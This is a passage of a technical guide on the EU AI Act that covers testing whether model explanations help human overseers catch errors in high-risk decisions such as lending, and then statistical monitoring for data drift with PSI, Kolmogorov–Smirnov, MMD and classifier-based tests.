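If the exact interventional Shapley value for an input such as postcode is not zero, the model uses that input somewhere, but a value of zero does not prove that the model ignores it. Bilodeau and colleagues point to this mistake in a published analysis of clinical trials, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

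To find out what would change a decision, the officer should use a counterfactual or run the model again. A note beside the chart could read: "These figures compare the applicant with borrowers we approved. They do not show what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed."

A provider can manipulate explanations to hide problems with the model, so deployers and authorities should run some of these tests themselves. To do so, they must be able to submit altered cases to the model, and deployers should secure that right in the purchase contract.

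## Testing whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation can be faithful and stable and still lead a loan officer to make more mistakes than she would without it. Under Article 14(2), which AESIA reprints, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider should therefore judge an explanation tool by the errors that remain after the overseer has reviewed the system's output. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, uses a similar standard. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines effective oversight as involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes".

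Whether overseers say they like or trust explanations is a poor guide to what they do, though asking them is easier than running a test. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs for patients shown on a screen. Some cases came with only an AI suggestion, and others also included a simple display of feature importance. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations influenced their prescriptions.

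### Counting the errors that remain

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) define overreliance as the share of a system's wrong outputs that a person accepts. Underreliance means rejecting correct outputs. Automation bias leads to overreliance, but an overseer who distrusts the system can do just as much damage.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 80 are wrong. Overseer A overrides 50% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, while Overseer B overrides 60% and 3%.

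| | No overseer | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 80 | 40 | 32 |
| Right outputs overridden | 0 | 46 | about 28 |
| Errors left | 80 | 86 | about 60 |

Overseer A catches half of the system's errors but makes the overall result worse, because she also changes 46 of the system's 920 correct outputs to wrong ones. Overseer B leaves about 26 fewer errors than A, 8 from catching more wrong outputs and 18 from changing fewer correct ones. A test that counts only the errors people catch would miss most of this difference.

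The deployer's override rate would not reveal this either. A overrides 8.6% of all outputs and B about 7.6%, so their logs would look much the same.

More generally, if e is the system's error rate, c the share of wrong outputs the overseer overrides and u the share of right outputs she overrides, the share of decisions that end up wrong is

e · (1 − c) + (1 − e) · u

Oversight lowers the number of errors only if c / u is greater than (1 − e) / e. With an error rate of 8%, the overseer must be more than 11.5 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. Overseer B, with a ratio of 20, meets this requirement, but overseer A, with a ratio of 10, does not. The required ratio rises as the system improves. If the provider cuts the error rate to 2%, the ratio must exceed 49, and even B would introduce more errors than they corrected.

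This treats all errors as equally bad, but they seldom are. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are all refusals of family aid, and wrongly refusing a family does five times as much harm as wrongly paying one. Without an overseer, the harm is 80 · 5 = 400. With Overseer A, it is 40 · 5 + 46 = 246, so she is well worth having. The provider should set these weights before seeing any test results, since it could otherwise choose weights that make almost any overseer look useful.

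### What happened when researchers ran the comparison

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. This meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. People working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of people alone or AI alone. Neither explaining the AI's output nor showing its confidence made a significant difference.

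The experiments varied greatly, so this average doesn't show whether a particular explanation helps a particular group of overseers. Given the average, though, the burden of proof is on the provider to show that it does.

Many earlier studies had seemed more encouraging. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight of them and found that explanations had brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but that the AI would have done better alone. In one study, people recognised fake reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone recognised them 87% of the time. People who obey a more accurate system will also improve, so this kind of gain is not evidence of oversight.

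Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 online participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Every assisted group saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. On beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time. People who saw its recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the main reasons for the recommendation were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

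Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. The overall figures combine these opposite effects. Book reviews were a partial exception, perhaps because most participants found the AI's mistakes there easy to spot. On beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI's help useful when it came with explanations written by a person, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, but their accuracy was not significantly better.

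Readable models can have a similar drawback. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people used a linear model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people saw the model's coefficients. Those who saw the coefficients of a two-input model were better at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow it any more closely when it was right.

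The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see this coefficient corrected the price less than those who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from the odd layout. A data team can still use a readable model's coefficients to predict where it will fail, which is how the researchers found their example. But the result suggests that the overseer's screen should not show the whole model by default.

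### Experts and biased systems

The participants in these experiments were not professionals, but the EDPS cites a 2023 study of 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested AI explanations in a trial described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, a medical publication, 226 of them received AI predictions with explanations, in the form of heat maps over chest X-rays, and 231 received predictions alone.

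Without help, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The researchers also showed them deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse this loss. The heat maps showed evidence of the fault by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density, but many clinicians did not act on it.

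Other results from medicine are also modest. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both AI predictions and saliency maps. The gain from adding saliency maps was not statistically significant.

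The largest test with professions relevant to a bank comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. One group received no recommendations, a second received them from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The recommendations came with a grade for each characteristic, derived from LIME.

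The professionals followed the two models equally often, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic one led them to discriminate against women and shifted their choices against Italians.

The professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. The result is bad for oversight because the professionals lost much of the models' accuracy and still absorbed the generic model's bias. Everyone who received recommendations also received explanations, so the experiment cannot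 isolate the effect of the explanations. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies of hiring compare the fairness of decisions made by people, by AI and by the two together.

### Why explanations sometimes work

Vasconcelos and colleagues have the best account of the conflicting results. They argue that people compare the effort of checking an output with the effort of doing the task themselves or accepting the answer. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

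Five studies with 731 participants used mazes to test whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors. The AI named one of four exits as the right one and was wrong in 20% of cases. The explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference to overreliance, meaning how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. In large mazes, which are hard to solve unaided, it reduced overreliance. A written list of moves, such as "left, up, right", was no better than no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. Overreliance was also lower when a correct answer paid 50 cents instead of one cent.

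Unlike most high-risk decisions, the maze task lets people check the answer with certainty, by comparing the path with the walls. A loan officer who reads that high debt added 9.25 points to the predicted risk has nothing to compare that figure with. She can only find out whether a predicted risk of 34% is reasonable by assessing the applicant herself, which the system was meant to save her from doing.

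An explanation that she can check against the file might therefore help her more. If the system shows the income it used next to the source payslip, she can spot a missing zero in seconds. This would catch errors in the data but not a model that has learned the wrong relationship. A bank would also have to test whether it works for its own officers.

Relative skill also matters. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations beat both partners when people were better than the AI (by 0.46 standard deviations) and fell short of the AI when it was the better one (by 0.54). They illustrate this with one study that used the same design for different tasks:

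| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their tentative explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a provider should worry most about oversight where its system clearly outperforms the overseers, because an explanation will not give them the skill to judge it.

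### A test protocol

A provider can run the comparison before release, and deployers can repeat it with their own staff. The draft European standard on human oversight has a clause on testing for automation bias. The following design draws on the experiments above.

The participants should be the people who will do the job, with the same training, time per case and workload they will have in practice. If officers have two minutes for an application, a test that allows ten will overstate how many errors they catch. The test should also reproduce their usual incentives. The EDPS observes that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. If an officer must justify each override to her manager at work but not in the test, she will behave differently in the test.

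A test of whether explanations help people catch errors must include some wrong outputs. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a positive result, but its participants saw only correct advice, so it could not reveal overreliance. Errors should also be about as frequent as in real use. If a third of the test cases are wrong, participants soon learn to distrust everything, and their vigilance will not carry over to a job where 8% are wrong.

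The planted errors should be ones that a careful expert could recognise from the file. A refused applicant who would have repaid is not necessarily such an error, because about 66 of every 100 applicants with a score of 34% repay. The tester can instead change an income of €30,000 to €3,000 in the model's input, leave the payslip as it is, and run the real model and explanation tool on the altered data. Participants then see the explanation that such a fault would produce in practice. Some errors should follow a pattern, like the age bias in Jabbour's trial, since officers may notice single mistakes but miss a systematic one.

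Participants should be assigned at random to one of three groups:

- Officers who decide without the system.
- Officers who see its output and calibrated probability.
- Officers who see the same screen with the explanation added.

Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the explanation. Comparing each group's errors with the system's own errors on the same cases shows whether oversight improves on the system alone. For each group, the provider should report overreliance, underreliance, total errors and time per case, and break the errors down by gender, nationality and other relevant characteristics. The breakdown is needed because, as the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues shows, the total can stay the same while the errors move from one group of applicants to another.

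This test needs more officers than many providers will expect. To distinguish a group that catches 50% of wrong outputs from one that catches 70%, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, each group must see about 90 wrong outputs. At an error rate of 8%, an officer who reviews 100 cases sees eight wrong outputs, so each group needs at least 12 officers. Distinguishing 50% from 60% takes about 385 wrong outputs, or 49 officers per group. Both figures are minimums, because answers from the same officer tend to be similar. A small bank cannot run such a test alone, but a provider with 20 client banks could pool their staff.

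A single test is not enough, because habits form over months and participants in Bansal's and Vasconcelos's experiments spent only about 13 to 20 minutes on the task. With practice, officers could get better at catching errors if they learn where the system fails, or worse if they learn that accepting its output is nearly always safe. Feedback probably affects what they learn, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained that they got none.

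The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends repeated checks, including measuring error detection and how often operators override the system. It also recommends periodically testing operators without the system, which would show whether they are losing the skill to judge it. The oversight arrangements should be reviewed whenever the system changes, according to the checklist, since an update can make earlier training obsolete. Retesting after about six months and after each major update seems a reasonable start, though no study cited here establishes the best interval.

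### Forced errors and live work

AESIA proposes that providers build a "forced error mode" into the product, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs and the deployer analyses how people respond. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor must notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In another, an official has to spot an amount of aid that does not match a family's income and needs.

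AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a forced error in live use could cause a real one. If a busy doctor accepts the false dose, a patient may receive it. If an officer accepts a false refusal, the software may send the letter before anyone can stop it. Planted cases can also contaminate the records the provider uses for monitoring or retraining.

However, this restriction is likely to make overseers' results better than their everyday performance, because people who know they are in a test environment look for errors. A good result therefore shows that overseers can recognise the errors, but not that they will do so when they are tired and have just seen 60 correct outputs.

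The EDPS goes a little further. Its checklist recommends regularly injecting anomalies wherever this neither harms operators' performance nor affects individuals, and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. One way to satisfy both bodies is to copy closed cases, with fictitious names, into a separate practice queue that looks like the real one. The copies should have no connection to payments, letters or medical devices, and the software should label them in the logs so that nobody later mistakes them for real decisions. Staff should know that these exercises take place, but not which cases are planted. Mixing copies into the live queue would be more realistic, but real people's safety would then depend on a software filter working every time, a risk that is hard to justify for insulin doses.

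Even harmless exercises can distort behaviour. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, officers may start overriding correct outputs, which is how Overseer A made 86 errors.

### Alternatives to explaining every output

Changing how overseers work may help them catch errors more than a better chart would. For example, they could record their own judgement before they see the system's. In the third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who later saw its coefficients were no longer worse at correcting its mistakes than those who didn't. The design also differed from the earlier experiments in other ways, so the order of steps may not fully explain the result.

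Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study of "cognitive forcing", which includes measures such as making people wait before they see an explanation. These measures reduced overreliance, but people also rejected more right answers, and they did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. The extra rejections can easily cancel out the benefit. If making a judgement first raised the share of wrong outputs Overseer A catches from 50% to 60%, and the share of right outputs she overrides from 5% to 6%, she would leave 87 errors instead of 86. Cognitive forcing also takes longer, so it is best suited to infrequent, serious decisions.

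Warning people about unusual cases takes less effort. In the fourth apartment experiment, people corrected the price more when a message pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the message, showing the coefficients no longer did significant harm. However, the researchers wrote the message for apartments they already knew were odd, whereas a real system has to detect such cases itself and will miss some.

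Another option is to send people only the cases where the system's confidence is low. In Bansal's review tasks, the AI made eight mistakes in 50 cases, and seven of them were in the half where its confidence was lower. If the same share held for the 1,000 recommendations, the 500 with lower confidence would contain 70 of the 80 errors. Overseer A, reviewing at the same rates as before, would catch 35 of them and wrongly change about 22 correct outputs. This would leave about 67 errors, compared with 86 if A reviewed all 1,000 recommendations.

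Under this approach, nobody sees the ten confident errors, which may be the most serious, and the remaining 500 decisions become fully automated, which the GDPR restricts. A lender could instead review those 500 decisions more briefly and examine a random sample closely. The EDPS suggests sampling decision logs at a fixed rate, such as 10%. It also warns against assuming that a system will hand over difficult cases on its own, so the provider has to build and test a rule for handing them over.

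For the most serious decisions, the EDPS recommends that more than one person review the case independently, with a procedure for disagreements. The choice of procedure greatly affects how many errors remain. Suppose two officers have Overseer A's habits and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can override the system alone, they catch 75% of its errors but leave 110 errors in total. If both must agree, they catch only 25% but leave 62. Real officers look at the same screen and tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figures would be closer to those for one officer.

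The provider can also divide the task so that the system does only the parts it does better than the person. A bank's system might calculate whether the applicant can afford the repayments and leave her unusual circumstances to the officer. This could plausibly help, but Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided tasks in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 standard deviations was not statistically significant.

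A provider may find that none of these arrangements reduces harm. Walter (2023) argued in a policy brief on the proposed Act that nobody should then rely on human oversight. Article 14 still requires an overseer, but the provider should not count her as a safeguard in its risk management. It would have to make the system safer or narrow its intended purpose. If the system needs frequent correction to avoid harm, the EDPS advises keeping it out of use until the provider has fixed it.

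## Setting up monitoring for changes in the data

A loan officer who sees one application at a time is unlikely to notice that the share of applicants with high debt has risen from 20% to 30% in a year. Monitoring can catch such a change, but only if the provider has decided in advance which data to compare and how large a difference should trigger an alert.

### What can change

Drift can affect either factor of the joint distribution of inputs x and outcome y:

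P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Suppose the two-input credit model is exactly right when the lender starts using it. The four combinations of debt and employment are equally common and have default rates of 34%, 20%, 14% and 6%, so the overall rate is 18.5%. Four different events could then disturb the data:

| Change | Credit example | Visible in the inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift: P(x) changes | A campaign raises the share of applicants with high debt from 50% to 70% | Yes |
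| Concept drift: the risk at given inputs changes | Interest rates rise, and 45% of people with high debt and short employment default instead of 34% | No |
| Change in outcome frequency: P(y) changes | A recession raises the default rate to 30%, but defaulters and repayers have the same profiles as before | Slightly |
| Broken data feed: the recorded x changes | A supplier starts sending monthly income instead of annual income | Usually |

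In the first example, the overall default rate rises to 21.9% even though the model's prediction for every combination is still right. A rise in defaults therefore does not prove concept drift.

The recession example is easier to follow with the distribution split the other way, as P(y) · P(x | y). If only P(y) changes, which researchers call label shift, then by Bayes' rule everyone's odds of default rise by the same factor, here about 1.9. The true risk for an applicant with high debt and short employment rises from 34% to 49%, so the model now badly underestimates it. But the share of applicants with high debt rises only from 50% to 53%, which a test on the inputs could easily miss. Label shift is a strong assumption for credit, because recessions usually hit some trades harder than others.

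Cobb and Van Looveren (2023), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, point out that identifying a change that affects only P(y | x), the probability of an outcome given the inputs, requires outcome data. A test that finds no change in the inputs therefore doesn't show that a credit model is still accurate, and the lender has to measure performance separately.

A broken feed can look like data drift and concept drift at once. If a supplier switches from annual to monthly figures, an income of €36,000 arrives as €3,000, and recorded incomes of €3,000 now belong to people who repay. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives a subtler example, in which a scorecard treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks the whole population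 for marketing purposes, everyone gains an enquiry even though their risk hasn't changed. Population tests cannot distinguish this from a real change in customers, so someone has to investigate the cause. Simple checks on units, ranges, missing values and software versions should run before any statistical test.

### Indicators from the risk assessment

In guide 13, on post-market monitoring, AESIA (2025) divides a monitoring system into four parts:

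- a capture system that collects data on the model, its infrastructure, its users and its security;
- a recording system that stores these data;
- an alert system that notifies staff when an indicator leaves its expected range;
- an analysis interface in which staff can examine the records.

The provider first chooses the indicators based on its risk assessment, then builds the four parts around them. AESIA uses "indicator" to mean a measurement with an expected range and a known consequence. For example, a blood sugar reading of 115 mg/dL becomes an indicator once the provider has set an acceptable range of 70 to 99 and decided that a higher value calls for a closer look at the patient.

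For a lender, one risk might be that the model refuses good applicants with short employment because the job market has changed. Suitable indicators would be the share of applicants with short employment, their refusal rate and, later, their repayment record. The lender can probably drop any indicator that doesn't correspond to a risk, which will reduce false alarms.

Some useful indicators need no statistics. In one of AESIA's examples, an insulin pump that normally makes about 45 predictions a minute suddenly makes 3,640, and staff trace the problem to a single device.

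AESIA's annex lists indicators to monitor, with example thresholds. The list is more useful than the thresholds, which providers should not copy. For a system that reads text, the annex gives an average input length of 6.8 tokens (words or parts of words) with a standard deviation of 2.1, and accepts any average from 1 to 100. The average of 1,000 such inputs has a standard error of only about 0.07, so a rise to 8 would be unmistakable, yet inputs could become ten times as long without triggering an alarm. The annex also accepts error rates up to 10% and accuracy down to 85%, so an error rate of 12%, which means 88% accuracy, breaches the first limit but not the second.

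The guide, dated 10 December 2025, quotes Article 72(3) as it stood before the 2026 amendment, so providers should use the wording in the amended Act.

### What to log

The log has to contain the data needed to calculate the indicators. For a loan application, this means at least the date, the inputs as the model received them, their source, the model version, the output and any alert. AESIA (2025) lists all of these as typical log contents in guide 12, on records. The source and the version are easy to forget, but without them the data team cannot tell a change in applicants from a change of supplier or software.

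The draft European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, has headings for five classes of events. A lender might use them as follows:

| Class of event in the draft (shortened) | Possible log entry |
|---|---|
| Hazardous situations relevant to systems presenting a risk (5.5.2) | The model scored an application with an impossible income |
| Other events relevant to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (5.5.3) | The refusal rate for one nationality doubled |
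| Potential substantial modifications (5.5.4) | A new model version or a changed refusal threshold |
| Post-market monitoring (5.5.5) | Inputs, score and later repayment |
| Support for the deployer's monitoring (5.5.6) | A warning to the loan officer and her override |

In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the European draft had reached its enquiry stage and that the related international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft stage. The European draft also has a heading for continual reassessment of which events to log, so a lender should expect to revise its list in any case.

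Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is too short for a credit model. Lenders often define default over twelve months, so a lender that deleted its logs after six would lose the model's predictions before it could compare them with outcomes. It would also have no data from the same season a year earlier to compare with current data.

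Monitoring for drift requires past data, but data protection law limits how much the lender can keep, because a log of loan applications is a detailed file on people's finances. One solution is to replace names with codes, restrict access, and eventually reduce old records to monthly counts per bin, which can be kept for longer. Keeping only counts rules out some tests, because they need individual records.

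### Sensitive data and Article 4a

A lender cannot check whether its model has become less fair to an ethnic group if it does not know who belongs to the group. Ethnic origin, health and religion are among the special categories of personal data, which the GDPR generally forbids organisations to process. Article 4a, which Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 inserted into the AI Act, allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data exceptionally, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

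- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
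- The provider's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

Deployers of high-risk systems may rely on the article under the same conditions if the possible bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article does not require them to look for bias.

The ban on sharing makes monitoring harder when a bank uses a software company's model, because the company must monitor the model but the bank holds the applicants' data. Article 4a does not let the bank send the company a file with each applicant's ethnic origin. The bank can, however, calculate refusal and error rates for each group and send only those rates, provided the groups are large enough that nobody can identify a person from them.

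Article 4a also does not give providers general permission to log sensitive data in case they become useful. A provider that wants to repeat a bias check every year should plan each check as a separate exercise, keep the group totals and delete the individual records. Age, gender and nationality are not special categories of personal data, so the ordinary GDPR rules apply to them.

### Reference data, windows and subgroups

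The provider compares current data with a fixed sample, called the reference data. The training data are often a poor choice for this. A credit model is usually trained on people who received loans, because only they can repay or default. If the lender compares all its new applicants with past borrowers, it will find a large difference on the first day. A better reference for the inputs is all applications from a period in which the system, or the process it replaced, worked normally. For the model's scores, Cobb and Van Looveren also advise against using the training data. Models often fit their training cases unusually well, so scores on those cases can differ from scores on new ones.

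The reference should stay fixed. Suppose the share of applicants with high debt rises by two percentage points a month, from 50% to 74% in a year. If the lender compares each month with the one before, the population stability index (explained below) is only about 0.002 each time, but comparing the final month with the original reference gives 0.25. *What Changed?* (2026) proposes a detector that separates changes in the inputs from changes in their relation to the outcome, and it resets the reference after each alarm. For a high-risk system, a person should decide whether to reset the reference after finding the cause of the alarm, because otherwise the new reference may contain the fault.

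The window is the period whose data the provider compares with the reference. With a short window, the provider can detect a sudden fault quickly but may miss a small change because there are few cases. A longer window includes enough cases to make small changes easier to detect, but it delays detection. A bank with 10,000 applications a year receives about 40 per working day and 830 a month, so it could check its data feeds daily, its main inputs monthly and its smaller groups every quarter or half-year.

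The bank needs to check groups separately. Suppose a group makes up 5% of applicants and its share with high debt rises from 50% to 80%. The share among all applicants rises only to 51.5%, too small a change to trigger any sensible threshold. But the bank receives only about 42 applications a month from this group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 195 cases, which takes nearly five months to collect. For the smallest groups, reading individual files may be more informative than any statistical test.

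### Four ways to compare old and new data

Suppose the lender sorts applicants into three bins by debt-to-income ratio. In the reference data, 50% are in the low bin, 30% in the middle bin and 20% in the high bin. In the current window, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%.

The *population stability index* (PSI) is the usual measure in banking. With qⱼ as the reference share of bin j and Pⱼ as its current share, it is

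PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

In this example, the index is (−0.1) · (−0.223) + 0 + 0.1 · 0.405 = 0.063. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. Calculating the index requires only the counts per bin. It becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one of the two periods, so the lender has to merge rare bins or add a small number to each bin's count.

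The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares cumulative shares. In the reference data, 50% of applicants are in the low bin and 80% in the low or middle bin. The current figures are 40% and 70%, so the largest gap is 0.10. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. Software usually applies it to the raw values, which avoids having to choose bins. It works only for inputs with a natural order, such as income, and not for categories such as application channel.

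*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) can compare many inputs at once. It starts with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are, and calculates

MMD² = average similarity within the old data + average similarity within the new data − 2 · average similarity between old and new

If nothing has changed, two old cases are on average as similar as an old and a new one, and the result is close to zero. With the simplest kernel, which assigns 1 to two applicants in the same bin and 0 to any other pair, the example gives 0.38 + 0.34 − 2 · 0.35 = 0.02. To check whether chance could explain this result, the software shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a result at least as large. MMD can detect a change in how inputs combine, such as high rents now occurring with low incomes, even if each input looks stable on its own. However, it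 needs individual records, the amount of computation grows with the square of their number, and the result depends heavily on the kernel.

The fourth method is to train a *classifier to tell old data from new*. The provider must first remove dates and sequential numbers, which would reveal the period even without drift. It then labels each case by period, trains the classifier on half of the cases and tests it on the rest. If the classifier does significantly better than chance, the periods differ. In the example, even the best possible classifier would be right only 55% of the time, since most applicants could come from either period. To look for the cause, the provider can start with the cases the classifier most confidently assigns to the new period.

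### How well the detectors work

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared detectors on two collections of small images. They altered the images in various ways, for instance by adding noise, rotating them or removing part of one class, and ran each test at the 5% level. The table gives the share of the simulated changes that four of the approaches detected:

| New cases | Model outputs, tested separately | Raw inputs, tested separately | Raw inputs, MMD | Old-versus-new classifier |
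|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 14% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 36% | 28% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 55% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 72% | not run | 67% |

Running Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the image model's output probabilities worked best overall. This is convenient for a lender, which already stores its model's scores. But the average score may stay the same even when the applicants change, for example if high debt becomes more common and short employment less so, as du Pisanie and colleagues warn. A model's outputs also leave out information that was irrelevant in training but may matter now. The lender should therefore test both the scores and the main inputs.

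Removing part of one class was the closest equivalent to a change in outcome frequency, and it was among the hardest changes to detect. The best approach detected it in 7% of trials with 100 cases and 70% of trials with 10,000.

Rabanser and colleagues also found a significant difference between the official training and test images in a collection of handwritten digits, although researchers had treated the two sets as random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. This difference did not harm the model, so a detector can correctly flag a change that is unimportant.

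These experiments ran each test once, on images. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors on continuous streams from seven real datasets, with sudden and gradual changes inserted. Most of the detectors monitor the model's error rate, so they need outcomes. Two of these, SEED and STEPD, were the most consistent. A detector that monitors only the inputs ranked first in every dataset when the inputs suddenly swapped places, but about thirteenth when one class became rarer or changed its label. It also ranked about thirteenth when all high values of one input disappeared, even though this is a change in the inputs. Monitoring the inputs therefore does not guarantee detecting every kind of data drift. Most detectors were worse at detecting gradual changes than sudden ones.

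The detectors that did best in this benchmark would be less useful to a lender, because Cerqueira and colleagues assumed that the true outcome is known immediately after each prediction. They also shuffled the data before inserting the changes, which removed any seasonal pattern.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 inputs and no drift. With ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, the PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days when there were 50 cases a day, on 29 days when there were 100, and on fewer than two when there were 200. Much of this is due to chance, because with ten bins and 50 cases the PSI averages about 0.18 even when the population has not changed. The bank with 40 applications a day should therefore not calculate the PSI daily.

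In Singh's simulation, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised almost no false alarms and detected a large shift in age on up to 90% of days. MMD with default settings almost never detected the shift, perhaps because the other 13 inputs had not changed and diluted the difference. The study is small and covers one dataset, but it is a good reason for a provider to insert artificial changes into its own data and see which ones its detector finds.

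### Significance and importance

The PSI of the three-bin example is 0.063 whether the shares come from 100 applicants or 20,000. A significance test behaves differently. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences from the reference, relative to the expected counts. For n applicants it is

n · (0.1² / 0.5 + 0 + 0.1² / 0.2) = 0.07 · n

| Applicants in the window | PSI | Chi-square statistic |
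|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.063 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0.063 | 7 |
| 20,000 | 0.063 | 1,400 |

With three bins and a stable population, the statistic exceeds 5.99 in only 5% of windows. By this threshold, a change of the same size is not significant with 50 applicants, but is significant with 100 and highly significant with 20,000.

In very large samples, even trivial changes become statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a lender whose share of male customers moves from 50% to 50.5% in samples of 100,000. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects the hypothesis of stability with a p-value of 0.15%, although few lenders would care about a change this small.

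The PSI's rule of thumb does not show whether a change matters either. Under that rule, a PSI of 0.063 is not a substantial change. But if the default rates in the three bins are 5%, 10% and 25%, the expected default rate rises from 10.5% to 12.5%, and the lender can expect almost a fifth more defaults. If the same ten percentage points had moved between two bins with nearly equal risk, the expected default rate would hardly have changed.

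A provider therefore needs two thresholds. The statistical threshold limits how often chance alone causes an alarm, and the practical threshold defines how large a change has to be before it matters. A change should trigger an alarm only if it crosses both. If a change is large but not statistically significant, the provider should wait for more data or extend the window. If it is statistically significant but small, the provider only needs to log it.

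The practical threshold is best expressed in terms the people responsible can discuss, such as a rise of one percentage point in expected defaults. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two simple alternatives: the largest relative change in any bin (here a 50% rise in the high bin) and the overlap between the two distributions (here 90%).

### How false alarms add up

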